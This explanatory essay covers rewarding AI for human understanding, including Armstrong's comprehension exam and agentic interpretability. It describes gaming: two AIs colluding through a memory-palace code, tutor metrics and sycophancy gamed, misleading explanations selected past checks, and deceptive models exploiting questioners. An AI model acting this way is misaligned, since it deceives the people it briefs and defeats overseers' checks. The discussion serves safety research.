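# Optimising AI systems for human comprehension, and how measures of understanding get gamed

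## What it means to reward an AI for being understood

Optimising an AI system for human comprehension means training the system, or choosing among its outputs, so that the people who deal with it understand a plan it proposes, a finding it has produced, or how it behaves. AI safety researchers are interested in this because someone who cannot follow a plan is badly placed to approve, veto or correct it. Training needs a number to maximise, but understanding is not a number, so designers have to pick an *understanding proxy*, something measurable that stands in for a person's understanding, such as a rating, a quiz score or a prediction.

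### A plan before a committee

Suppose a health authority asks an AI system for a better way to treat one kind of cancer, and the system proposes a new drug schedule. The plan is sound according to the system's own model of the disease. A committee of two oncologists, a statistician, a nurse and a lay member must decide whether to allow it. The system has given them a written briefing in which every sentence is true.

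A true answer can still fail the committee by being misleading or incomprehensible. *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes both faults. His example of a misleading answer is that a strategy will reduce the incidence of cancer, with no mention that it does so because everyone will be dead. In a milder case, the committee might be told that five-year survival rises among patients who complete the new treatment, but not that this is because the frailest patients die before completing it. Armstrong's example of an incomprehensible answer is a forecast about the ratios of four proteins and the average electronegativity in the Earth's orbit, which he thinks an expert would understand little better than a layman would. An answer can also have both faults. If designers had a good formal definition of "humans have cancer" but none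 of "humans are still alive", people would know that the plan removes cancer but could not work out whether anybody survives it.

One reply is that the committee should defer to the system on the strength of its record. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, start from the case where that reply is strongest, in which an AI both produces and verifies results more reliably than people could. They argue that even then, people have to work out what they want, deliberate about trade-offs and answer for collective choices. Even if verification established that the drug schedule adds four months of life and causes nerve damage in one patient in ten, people would still have to decide whether that trade is worth making. Their case rests on reasoning and two hypothetical scenarios, so it gives a reason to want understanding but no evidence about how to produce it.

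### A working definition

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but several discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) tie it to what a person can do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who, by contrast, memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little.

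For working purposes, a person understands a plan to the extent that they can answer new questions about it, predict what it will do in cases they have not seen, and recognise what would change their mind. A committee member who understands the drug schedule can say what happens if the second dose comes a week late, identify which of ten new patients would do badly on it, and say which result from the first hospital should stop the programme.

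The part about changing one's mind comes from another of Armstrong's posts, *Understanding the important facts* (2017). He worried that an AI could improve people's grasp of many pointless variables, such as air pressure in Antarctica, while leaving out the ones they care about. He therefore proposed that a person understands the important facts about a possible world if no short statement that improves their accuracy would radically change their verdict on it. A member who would withdraw approval on hearing about the frail patients had not understood the plan. Because a true fact can be put in the worst possible light, Armstrong then amended the test so that an alarming statement doesn't count against someone's understanding if a further true statement would reverse its effect.

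Testing understanding with questions also requires a standard for passing. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, suggest one for both people and machines. The questions have a fixed scope, and the answerer must earn a passing grade across it. Some wrong answers and some "I don't know" are acceptable, but ridiculous answers are not. The last condition matters for a committee, because a member who gets nine questions right but assumes on the tenth that dead patients count as cured should not pass.

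How much understanding is enough depends on who is asking and why. Zhu and colleagues point out that a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities without having the same knowledge. What is true does not vary in this way, but a simplification can be false and still improve someone's understanding. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives the example of a second-grader who thinks that humans descended from apes, which is strictly false but clearly better than thinking that humans did not evolve. Armstrong left open whether an AI should offer inaccurate information that gives people a more accurate impression overall. Anyone who designs a reward for comprehension has to decide this, if only by default.

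It is also unclear whether a briefing can deliver understanding at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Myles Burnyeat held that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does. I can let you know the time of a train by stating it, but a teacher who explains diabetes has no guarantee that her students will understand it as she does. Stephen Grimm disagrees. He argues that "traffic" fully explains why someone is late, and that the hearer understands at once because they already have the concepts they need. If Grimm is right, the committee lacks the background concepts for its subject, and a good briefing could teach them given time.

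### Belief, agreement, trust and the feeling of understanding

A reward meant for understanding can easily reinforce something that only resembles it, such as belief. Someone who believes that a plan works has only assented to it, and the philosopher Alison Hills notes that a person can accept even a "because" claim on someone else's word while barely grasping how its parts connect.

Understanding is different from both agreement and trust. If someone fully understands a plan and votes against it, a system meant to produce understanding has succeeded, but a system rewarded for yes votes has failed. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that an explanation can also raise a person's trust in an AI without improving their understanding of how it works.

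*Felt understanding* is a person's own sense or report of having understood. *Tested understanding* is what the person can show by answering questions, predicting or solving problems. Psychologists have found that the two often differ. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, warned in the 1960s that a poor explanation can produce the feeling of understanding, and Henk de Regt later argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding.

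Studies of medical AI have measured both whether users believe they understand a system and whether they actually do, sometimes under the same name. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects questionnaire items under "understanding". One is "I understand how the AI system made the above assessment for Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which a user can agree with and be wrong. Another item, which has a right answer, asks which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis.

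### A ladder of proxies

The available proxies form a rough ladder, ordered by how much the person has to show.

| Proxy, as a committee member would meet it | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you feel you understand this plan?" | Felt understanding | Whether the feeling is right |
| "How helpful was this briefing?" | How much the member valued the briefing | Whether the member learned anything from it |
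| A fixed quiz | Answers to a small set of questions | Everything off the quiz, and whether the member grasped the answers or rehearsed them |
| Questions drawn at random from a very long list | Whether the member can answer across a range too wide to rehearse | Whatever the list omits, and tricks for answering correctly without a grasp of the plan |
| Prediction of new cases | Whether the member can foresee what the plan, or the AI, will do with an unfamiliar patient | Whether the member knows why |
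| A later task with no AI at hand | What the member can still do alone | Parts of the subject that the task never touches |

Armstrong's *comprehension exam* is based on drawing questions at random. The AI earns its reward when a person it has briefed answers the drawn question correctly. Researchers use the term *simulatability* when the person has to predict a model's output. An *unaided test* is one that people take after the AI's help has ended.

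A higher rung does not guarantee a better measurement, because the format matters too. According to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of how people understand a tool for assessing fairness, multiple-choice questions risk overstating understanding, since people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. Prediction tests can also miss misunderstandings. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people time-series plots with highlighted regions, which were supposed to mark what a simulated AI had used to sort each plot into one of two classes. Participants predicted the AI's choice on twenty plots with feedback, then on twenty without. In exploratory analyses, some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. In the same analyses, participants' ratings of themselves tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting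 was fully correct, and users of real systems usually cannot check whether an explanation is correct.

Measures higher on the ladder also take more time and effort to collect. A rating takes a few seconds, whereas an unaided test requires bringing the same people back, perhaps weeks later. This probably explains much of why some proxies are used in training and others aren't.

### Reward, optimisation and Goodhart's law

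In machine learning, a *reward* is a score that a training procedure gives to what a system does, and *optimisation* changes the system so that its scores rise. Optimisation can also happen without changing the system's internal parameters. For example, an office that generates fifty briefings and keeps the one that committees rate as clearest is optimising for that rating.

A measure can be gamed without anyone intending to cheat. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes language models that wrote programs in a loop that promoted new programs based on their test scores. The models wrote programs that depended on the particular test configuration, and 30% of the apparent improvements failed to carry over to new cases.

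A widely used way to train chat systems is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the steps. People rank pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. Training then adjusts the first model to raise its score from the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

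If the committee members ranked the briefings, RLHF would favour the kind they preferred, and they might prefer a briefing because it was clearer or because it agreed with what they already thought. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues on these grounds that developers should judge a clinical recommendation by clinical outcomes specified in advance, not by how satisfied the raters were.

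The worry is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, after central banks had begun to set policy using monetary statistics and those statistics had become unreliable. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that training a deep learning model consists of improving a measure, so the measure is the target by definition. The same problem occurs in schools as *teaching to the test*, where preparing students for a particular test raises their scores without a matching gain in what the test was meant to measure.

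*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though, and does not imply that every proxy becomes harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. For a committee, the weak form would be quiz scores that rise while understanding stays the same, and the strong form would be members who understand the plan less accurately than when they began.

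### Measuring a system and training one

A researcher who uses a quiz to compare two finished briefing systems needs the score to track understanding only for the briefings those systems write. A developer who trains a system on the score needs it to do so for every briefing that training might lead the system to write, including kinds that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built a metric of how well an AI tutor fits its teaching to the learner. The tutor designs five activities for each learner and makes five choices about each activity, such as how complex the content should be and how much support to give. The metric scores each of the 25 choices against the learner's situation, from −1 to +1, and averages the scores. The researchers audited a leading model on 2,000 learner scenarios, then trained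 an open model to correct the weakest cases. The metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on those cases. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which version they were reading, fell from 4.46 to 3.03, while their ratings of unmodified cases did not change.

A metric that scores a tutor's choices one at a time and averages them is highest when the tutor repeats the single best choice, so the trained model did that. The researchers conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". Their metric scored teaching rather than what learners understood, but a quiz that scores answers one at a time and averages them has the same structure.

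OpenAI provides a commercial example, though a less clear-cut one. The company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from ChatGPT users to compare candidate models in small trials, and its update of 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on the same kind of data, according to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*. The updated model flattered and agreed with its users too readily. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its later account named several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal. The whole effect therefore can't be attributed to the signal based on user reactions.

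The standard precaution is to keep one test out of training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes two ways this can fall short. If developers look at the reserved results often enough when choosing which version to keep, those results begin to shape the system. And new questions scored by the same biased judge will reveal memorised answers but not the judge's bias.

Much therefore depends on three questions. Can anyone write down what a committee must grasp about a treatment in a form that a training procedure can score? Can anyone check that a person has understood without relying on another check that itself needs checking? What happens to each proxy on the ladder when a capable system trains against it for a long time? *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives a reason to expect the third problem to get harder, since more capable models can exploit subtler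 gaps between a proxy and the objective it stands for.

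## Designs that pay an AI for what a person comes to understand

Armstrong's comprehension exam began as an attempt to get usable truth out of an AI. He explains in *True understanding comes from passing exams* that truth alone is not conceptually hard to get, because designers can have the AI report some formal property of its own model of the world. But the report may mean nothing to the person reading it.

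Armstrong's first idea was to use a person as a "truth channel" between two AIs. One AI, the *tutor*, knows some facts and must get them across to the other, the *invigilator*. The tutor can speak only to the person, who then speaks to the invigilator. If the facts arrive intact, the person ought to have understood them. Armstrong saw that this fails because a person can relay a message without understanding it, and the invigilator would do best by asking the person for everything they remember and reconstructing the message itself. He therefore limited the person to a single yes-or-no answer to a question that the tutor could not foresee.

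### The exam, step by step

The exam suits questions of the form "what will happen if we do this?", such as those about the health committee's drug schedule. Both AIs start from the same *prior*, P, which is the set of probabilities they assign before new evidence arrives. Here P might cover everything known about the cancer before the first hospital ran its trial. The designers then write an enormous number, N, of yes-or-no questions about the schedule in a formal language. They choose questions for which "yes" has a probability near 50% under P, and they include the negation of each one. For example, they would pair "Do more than half of patients over 75 finish the course?" with "Do half or fewer of patients over 75 finish the course?"

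Next, the tutor sees the trial results and updates P to a *posterior*, P′. It talks to a committee member and tries to get her to understand P′. Once she has left, a random draw picks one of the N questions. The invigilator, which has not seen the trial results, puts the formal question into terms she is likely to understand. It never meets her and learns nothing about what she heard. She reads the question and answers yes or no, and both AIs earn a reward if she is right.

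Holding an exam after every conversation would be tedious, so in Armstrong's design a surprise exam happens with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, the member uses what she has learned. Each part of the design blocks a particular way of cheating.

| Part of the design | The cheat it blocks |
|---|---|
| One question drawn at random from a huge list | The tutor has the person memorise a few meaningless answers |
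| A tutor that doesn't know the question and can't speak once the person has it | The tutor tells her what to say |
| Questions near 50-50 under P | The invigilator hints at whichever answer P makes likely |
| A negation for every question | The tutor tells her to say "no" every time, which would score 99% if 99% of the answers were "no" |
| An invigilator that knows only P | The invigilator gives the answer away |
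| An invigilator that never meets the person | The invigilator draws out what the tutor told her, works out the answer and passes it on |
| Exams at unpredictable times | The tutor briefs people properly only when an exam is due |

The answer key comes from the tutor's own posterior, not from what later happens to patients, so a member who passes has learned what the tutor believes. If the tutor is wrong about the frail patients, she will be too. The design also requires the tutor to work out P′ before the reward can influence that step, because otherwise the tutor could get more reward by settling on beliefs that are easy to teach.

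Armstrong claims only that passing an exam is a necessary part of understanding, since it is hard to see what someone has understood if they can't answer anything new. He adds that when N is too large to memorise, the person will need "some sort of compression or understanding or simplification". Most of the design's problems come from the differences between these three.

### What the arithmetic allows

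Armstrong was right that a long list of questions defeats plain memorisation. Suppose the member has memorised the correct answers to m of the N questions and guesses the rest. Her expected accuracy is m/N + ½(1 − m/N), which simplifies to ½ + m/(2N). If she knows 1,000 answers out of 1,000,000, she scores 0.5005. Recognising the negation of each memorised question would double the gain and bring her to 0.501. To reach 0.6, she would need to memorise 200,000 answers, or 100,000 if she also recognised the negations.

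However, many of the N questions can depend on the same facts. Suppose 20 hidden yes-or-no facts about the treatment settle every question on the list. One might be whether frail patients die before completing the course, and another whether a late second dose does any harm. Twenty such facts carry about as much information as a six-digit number. If the wording of each question makes clear which facts to consult and how to combine them, someone who has memorised those 20 bits gets full marks, even on a list of a billion questions. If each question turns on one fact and the list covers the facts evenly, someone who retains only ten of them still scores about 75% by guessing on the rest. The exam's protection therefore depends on the number of independent ways in which P′ differs from P, and the results of one trial may not provide many.

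Knowing 20 facts about a treatment may be a large part of understanding it, but someone who has memorised them as a string of 0s and 1s would also get full marks on the exam.

Detecting a modest success also takes a lot of exams, because each one yields a single right or wrong answer. To distinguish 60% accuracy from chance, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the usual approximation gives

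n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.1]² ≈ 153.

At one exam per thousand conversations, that means about 153,000 conversations, or more than eight years at a hospital that holds fifty a day. Excellent briefings can be identified much sooner, because eight exams are enough if people score 90%. Pooling results from many hospitals would also shorten the wait, but the pooled figure would measure the tutor's average briefing, not whether this committee understood this plan.

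Rare exams weaken the incentive too. If ε is one in a thousand, a briefing that raises accuracy by ten percentage points increases the tutor's average reward per conversation by 0.0001 of an exam reward. If the same system also gets a small reward for user ratings every time it speaks, the ratings will dominate its training. The designers could multiply the exam reward by a thousand to compensate, but that would make the signal much noisier.

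An average score can also hide rare but terrible mistakes. If 1,000 of the million questions concern whether patients survive, someone who gets all of those wrong and everything else right scores 99.9%. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule against ridiculous answers would catch this, but their rule of thumb is that checking for such answers takes 10,000 questions, compared with 1,000 for the average score. They accept that no school test could ask so many. Under Armstrong's surprise schedule, checking the average score would take one million conversations, and checking for ridiculous answers would take ten million.

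They propose using explanations to reduce the examiner's load. An answerer who states the procedure behind an answer gets credit for every other question that procedure covers, so the examiner can use the remaining questions elsewhere. In their example, half of the questions are about multiplication and half about literature. Once the answerer has given a sound procedure for multiplying, the examiner only needs to sample literature, and each literature question helps estimate the average about as much as four ordinary questions would. The saving depends on what they call substantive assumptions, namely that the answerer really used the stated procedure and would apply it reliably every time. Both assumptions are more plausible for a computer program than for a tired committee member.

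### A code in the memory palace

A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* described how the two AIs could win without teaching the person anything. The tutor compresses its advice into a short string, and the person memorises it with a memory palace, picturing items at fixed places in an imagined building. The invigilator then uses the string to answer the question. Armstrong replied that the invigilator gets no information from the person, so it could not read the string and would have to tell her how to use it without seeing it. The commenter answered that the invigilator could do this by turning the question about protein ratios and electronegativity into "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color".

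Armstrong conceded that this trick could work if a person were able and willing to do better with a memory palace than with real understanding. He thought it was brittle, because both AIs must know the exact sequence of objects, and he suggested breaking it by making each AI less certain about the other. He called it a "big unknown" whether memorised data would beat something like genuine understanding when the exam draws on at least a billion questions.

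The example of the 20 facts suggests that the answer depends on the subject. Where a few facts settle everything, the code needs only a few images, which people can memorise quite easily. Making the AIs less certain about each other should help against elaborate codes. Designers could, for instance, pick the invigilator at random from several systems built by different teams. But an obvious code, such as listing the main uncertainties in order of importance, needs hardly any coordination, and any invigilator that knows P might guess it. A member who used such a code would pass the exam and still be unable to say which result should stop the programme.

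Another commenter objected that questions that are easy for people to memorise need not have any connection with understanding. The AI could give the person a compressed table that maps each reworded question to a probability. The reply was that the person has to use the table in their head, and understanding helps people do that. This is plausible, since people generally remember an account that makes sense better than an arbitrary list. But it is the only thing that stops the AI from preparing people for the exam with a code instead of an explanation, and a capable tutor could test whether it holds by trying both methods on a large number of people.

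Armstrong's exam accepts only a yes or a no, so someone who relied on the code never has to explain her answer. Asking for reasons would help, because she would have to describe a red vase in an imaginary hallway, and any examiner would notice. But the tutor would then gain by rehearsing her reasons with her as well.

### Finding questions worth asking

The exam also needs a huge stock of machine-generated formal questions that people can't understand at first but could understand after rewording. A commenter found it hard to think of a subject that would supply them. The commenter's examples were about dynamical systems, such as whether the 2,356th parameter will exceed 21.783 after a given time, and no rewording would make that meaningful to anyone.

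Readable questions are easier to produce. Ten age bands, four stages of cancer, three doses and twenty-four monthly check-ups make 2,880 cases, and asking which of two cases has the better survival rate gives more than four million questions. Armstrong remarks that if people can already understand the questions on such a list, they might as well have the AI answer a batch of them directly. The exam would therefore be most useful in the subjects where it is hardest to write. A handful of facts about the drug could also settle most of the four million comparisons, which brings back the problem of the code.

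Another commenter worried that the questions might not be relevant. If the designers generate them by a systematic method that covers the AI's whole prior, most of the differences between P and P′ could be trivial from a human point of view. A person with a good broad grasp of the plan may then fail on the trivia, and a person who passes may still have missed the most important point. Armstrong agreed that this was an issue and said he was thinking about it. Four months later he published his criterion of important facts, which addresses the same problem.

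His own rule about 50-50 questions makes the gap worse. Before the trial, any sensible prior would have put the chance that the drug kills frail patients very low, so the designers would leave a question about it off the list. Yet the committee most needs to hear about this kind of update, because it overturns something everyone took for granted. The same problem arises in Armstrong's original example, in which cancer disappears because everyone is dead. Almost any prior would put the answer to "will anyone be alive?" far from 50-50, so the rule would exclude that question too.

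A follow-up comment suggested a third AI to set the questions. It would know P, and it would be rewarded when the invigilator rates a question near 50-50, when the tutor answers it correctly from P′, and when the person gets it wrong. The comment added that this was probably not quite right, since the exam needs questions that are hard but not impossible, and suggested an extra term based on whether the AIs can predict the person's success. This question-setter would look for gaps the tutor left, which a random draw finds only by luck. But its reward doesn't depend on whether a gap matters to anyone, and asking about something obscure is an easy way to make people fail.

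The commenter who raised relevance also doubted that designers could arrange for the two AIs to share a prior. In simple cases, they could roll back a copy of the tutor to before it processed the new evidence and use that copy as the invigilator. But if the tutor had processed the evidence before something else that belongs in the prior, they would have to reconstruct a state that never existed. Armstrong thought this was less of a problem, because implementing a goal is easier than making it clear. For a language model, the difficulty probably depends on how the model received the evidence. If the first copy read a trial report as a document, designers can easily withhold it from a second copy, but if the report was in the training data, they would need a version of the model trained without it.

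### Protecting the person's mind

The exam rewards an AI tutor for its effect on a person's mind, and one commenter guessed that Armstrong was assuming a further safety mechanism to stop the AI from modifying that mind in a terrible way. The design has no such mechanism. *Hacking humans* (2017), an earlier short post by Armstrong, distinguishes three ways an AI might "hack" a person: it might convince, trick or force them to do something specific, change their values so that they prefer certain outcomes, or completely overwhelm their independence and make them a weak subagent of the AI. In a comment, Armstrong said that the truth channel, given other reasonable precautions, resists manipulation of actions and values but is vulnerable to an AI that takes the person over completely.

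A tutor gains nothing by pushing the member towards one action, such as answering "yes", because "no" will be right just as often. Changing what she values doesn't help her answer a factual question either. But she might do very well in the exam if the AI had turned her into an extension of itself.

Some readers asked how an AI would differ from a charismatic human. Armstrong answered that people judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work, so a quiet rational chat seems fine, whereas depriving someone of sleep and repeating the same message for twenty days is brainwashing. He worried that an AI might get the results of brainwashing from the quiet chat. His formal warning sign was an AI being able to convince any person of any belief under a given set of conditions. Those conditions then don't constrain its power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. He added that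 conditions can pass this check and still be unsafe.

The exam gives some protection against false beliefs, because a tutor that persuades people of something false about the drug loses marks on those questions. But it doesn't penalise anything the questions don't cover. A tutor could explain the survival figures accurately while also making the committee feel that voting against the plan would be shameful. The exam alone gives the tutor no reason to do this, but adding a reward for approved plans would.

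*Optimisation in manipulating humans* takes a separate approach, looking at how much optimisation power the AI applies to a person. The reasoning is that an AI that wants someone to pursue a particular goal presumably has to work hard to bring that about, and that this effort might be detectable. The test would be awkward for a tutor, since good teaching also takes effort, and the amount of effort doesn't distinguish teaching oncology from instilling a loyalty.

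### The epistemic helper

In July 2020, a contributor to the forum LessWrong criticised *debate*, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue for rival answers and a person decides between them. The contributor objected that a debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, which gives it a reason to mislead. They proposed splitting the work between an *option generator*, which would suggest solutions that people would be likely to choose, and an *epistemic helper*, which would help them think the options through. A single system that did both would have an incentive to talk people into its own suggestions.

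The post illustrates the difference with a choice of holiday. Someone deciding between Bali and Alaska doesn't have the passport they need for Bali, but could get one quickly. The debater arguing for Bali won't mention the passport, and neither will its opponent, who knows the objection is easy to answer. The traveller would still benefit from knowing that they need to apply, and a helper rewarded for useful remarks would have a reason to tell them.

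The author admitted having no good proposal for building such a helper but listed ways to reward one. The judge could report whether they feel they understand the world better. Someone could also test whether the judge has become more capable, for example at predicting events, predicting how happy people will say they are, or finding solutions that are hard to discover but easy to check. The list also includes Armstrong's exam.

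The author expected that a system rewarded for being insightful would, by default, learn to make people feel helped instead of helping them, producing felt rather than tested understanding. A commenter then pointed out that a system rewarded for people's correct predictions could steer them towards easy questions, or steer the world towards the answers they had given. The author had already noticed a small case of this: when people predict their own happiness, the prediction may fulfil itself.

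The author replied that the danger depends on how powerful the helper is. For many subjects, making the world more predictable is much harder than teaching a person to predict it better, so a helper of limited power would teach. This is reasonable for weather or trial results, but less so for anything the person controls, such as whether the committee will meet its own deadline. Armstrong's exam avoids the problem differently. Its answer key is a posterior that the tutor has already computed, so changing the world afterwards earns nothing. But this also means the exam never tests the AI's beliefs against what happens.

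The author also mentioned a more ordinary drawback: people can be paralysed by considerations when they want a "one-handed economist" who gives a clear answer. A reward for insight has no natural stopping point, and a committee with a deadline might be better off with fewer insights.

### Agentic interpretability

More recent work has the AI teach people about itself. *Interpretability* is the study of why models behave as they do, usually by inspecting their inner workings. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model can also take an active part. In what they call *agentic interpretability*, the model talks with a user over many turns, builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses that picture to help the user understand the model better. They compare the model to a teacher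 who knows that success will be measured by how well the students understand.

The picture of the user can be as simple as a note that someone has never heard of gravitational waves, or as elaborate as a record of everything they have got right and wrong so far. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, a model's attempts to explain have to rely on luck or verbosity. The picture might also help the model find tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but could do with guidance. Their main example is chess, where earlier researchers had taught grandmasters some concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player. A talking version could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then set suitable puzzles and answer questions. The paper's examples are all hypothetical, and it proposes ways to build and evaluate such systems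 but doesn't specify a reward for training them.

Kim and colleagues want the model to learn as much about the user as is useful, whereas Armstrong kept his invigilator away from the person because anything it learned about her could help it secretly give her the answer. The two ideas are compatible as long as whoever tests the user afterwards excludes the teaching model from the test.

The authors say it is impossible to evaluate either side's mental model directly, so they use proxies. When the aim is to learn something from the model, an examiner can ask the user to predict its behaviour on new cases. For instance, if the model explains that it prefers answers in flowery language, the examiner can check whether the user can tell which new answers it will rate highly. If nobody can look up the true answer, as may happen with an unfamiliar chess concept, the examiner can see whether the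 player's rating improves. When the aim is to improve the model, the test is whether the changes the user makes after the conversation produce better outputs. The authors acknowledge the objection that this measures only the improvement in the model, which other methods might have achieved without anyone understanding anything.

Prediction tests are easier to game when people must predict the model's own behaviour, because a model can change its behaviour far more easily than it can change the course of a disease to fit a forecast. If developers trained a model on how well users predict it, the model could raise its score by becoming simpler, for example by refusing every medical question. Some developers might welcome a more predictable model, but its users would have learned nothing about the complicated model they set out to understand.

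The user's replies are also part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two users with the same training will ask different questions, and small changes in wording can change how the model responds, so researchers struggle to repeat an experiment or isolate what made a difference. They also can't easily tune the method without people present, since there would be no conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development, which is fast and cheap, and keeping real people for the final test. Groups face another problem, because five committee members would have five different conversations and nothing to examine together. For this, the paper proposes having the model write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, which people can check and correct.

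Another obstacle is that models often don't know why they behave as they do. The paper compares them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules of grammar. A model may handle long documents badly without knowing it. The authors hope that questioning will help the user and the model discover such things, with the user proposing test cases and the model showing what it does with them. A model that sincerely gives a wrong explanation would still fail a prediction test, as long as the examiner checks the user's predictions against the model's actual behaviour and not its own account.

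Agentic interpretability relies on cooperation, and the authors say it may not be the right tool for a model that successfully deceives people, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. For high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they think methods that inspect the model's internals may work better. They judged in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as a time when people could use cooperative models to catch up.

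They do suggest one way to use conversation on a model that might be lying, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to the model while switching off connections or amplifying activity inside it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with whatever the interventions revealed. They also argue that, even without access to the internals, sustaining a deception through a long, probing dialogue takes considerable effort and makes contradictions more likely. They report no experiment on either claim. They support the first by comparing the model to a suspect whose claims an interrogator can immediately check against physical evidence. The second assumes that deception puts a heavy cognitive load on a model, which may not be true. The method also shows the model in detail what its questioner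 knows, and a deceptive model could use that to choose the falsehoods she is least likely to catch.

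## The regress: how would one know that a person has understood?

Suppose the nurse on the health committee reads the AI's briefing and says she understands the drug schedule. This shows only felt understanding, so the chair gives her a ten-question quiz, and she gets every answer right. He wants to record that she understands the plan, but her score is good evidence of that only if several other things are true.

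The questions have to cover what matters. If all ten are about doses and dates, she can answer them perfectly without knowing that the frailest patients die before completing the course. She also has to understand the questions. When asked whether five-year survival rises, she may say yes while thinking of everyone who starts the treatment, although the question was about those who finish it. And somebody has to know the right answers. If the schedule is based on a pattern in the data that only the AI has found, the answer key comes from the AI, and her score measures how far she agrees with it.

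The chair can check each of these conditions, but every check has conditions of its own. He could ask an outside oncologist whether the quiz leaves anything out, but he would then need to know whether the oncologist understands the plan well enough to say. If he tested the oncologist too, he would need to know the same about whoever wrote that test.

Philosophers call a series like this an infinite regress. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses*, notes that almost everyone considers some regresses vicious and others benign, and he argues that they can be vicious for several reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, sometimes the regress is itself the reason to reject a theory, and sometimes it only reveals a different fault. The regress of checks seems to be of the second kind. The chair can stop checking whenever he likes,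 but the fault is that the last check may require as much understanding as the first.

### Which checks get easier

A further check does no harm if it requires less understanding than the one before. Only some of the chair's checks meet this condition.

| What the chair wants to confirm | What the checker needs | Is it easier than understanding the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's answers match the key | The ability to compare two sheets of paper | Yes |
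| She read the questions as he meant them | Ordinary English, to judge how she restates each question | Yes |
| The key is right about things in the trial records | Time, and the ability to count | Yes |
| The quiz covers what matters | A grasp of the whole plan, including effects that nobody has listed | No |
| The key is right about things only the AI has worked out | The AI's finding itself | No |

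Some proposals for supervising AI try to make every step easier than the last. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the idea behind several of them, including debate. Developers would train AI systems only on tasks that people can split into smaller and smaller subtasks, until a person can judge the smallest directly. The question "Is the schedule safe for patients over 75?" might be split into many questions about individual records, each of which the nurse can answer by reading one page.

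This works as long as the pieces add up to the whole, and somebody has to judge whether they do. If nobody asks how the drug interacts with a common blood-pressure tablet, the conclusion can be wrong even when every small answer is right. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that the proposals are not fully specified and that there may be no viable way to train such assistants safely.

### What several checks leave behind

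If no single check is reliable, the chair could use several. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a quiz, a written summary and an interview each catch 80% of misunderstandings and fail independently. Then 0.8% of misunderstandings (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008) would get past all three.

The checks probably won't fail independently, though, because the same people devised them from the same briefing. Suppose that 5% of misunderstandings concern something that none of the three checks touches, such as the frail patients. Each check can still catch 80% overall if it catches about 84% of the rest. Together, the three now miss

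0.05 + 0.95 × (0.15 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4%, which is nearly seven times as many. A fourth check with the same blind spot brings the figure down to 5.1%, and no number of them can bring it below 5%.

So far, the misunderstandings have arisen by accident. The blind spot matters much more if the AI selects explanations that pass the checks. Of the 54 misunderstandings in 1,000 that get through, 50 are in the blind spot. If the AI writes more explanations like the ones that passed, roughly the same share of its next batch of misunderstandings will be in the blind spot. The three checks caught about 95% of the first batch, but they will catch only about 7% of the second. After further rounds of selection, almost all the misunderstandings will be in the blind spot.

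Even truly independent checks will eventually let a misleading draft through if an AI makes enough attempts. One misleading draft in 125 passes all three checks by luck, so if an AI tries 500 misleading drafts, about four should pass.

Selection doesn't always favour misleading explanations. If everyone who reads an accurate briefing passes, it will easily beat a misleading one that works once in 125 attempts. But if the truth is hard to teach and only 30% of the people who read the accurate briefing pass, a simple false story from the blind spot will beat it, because everyone who believes that story passes.

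### Do the "important facts" end the regress?

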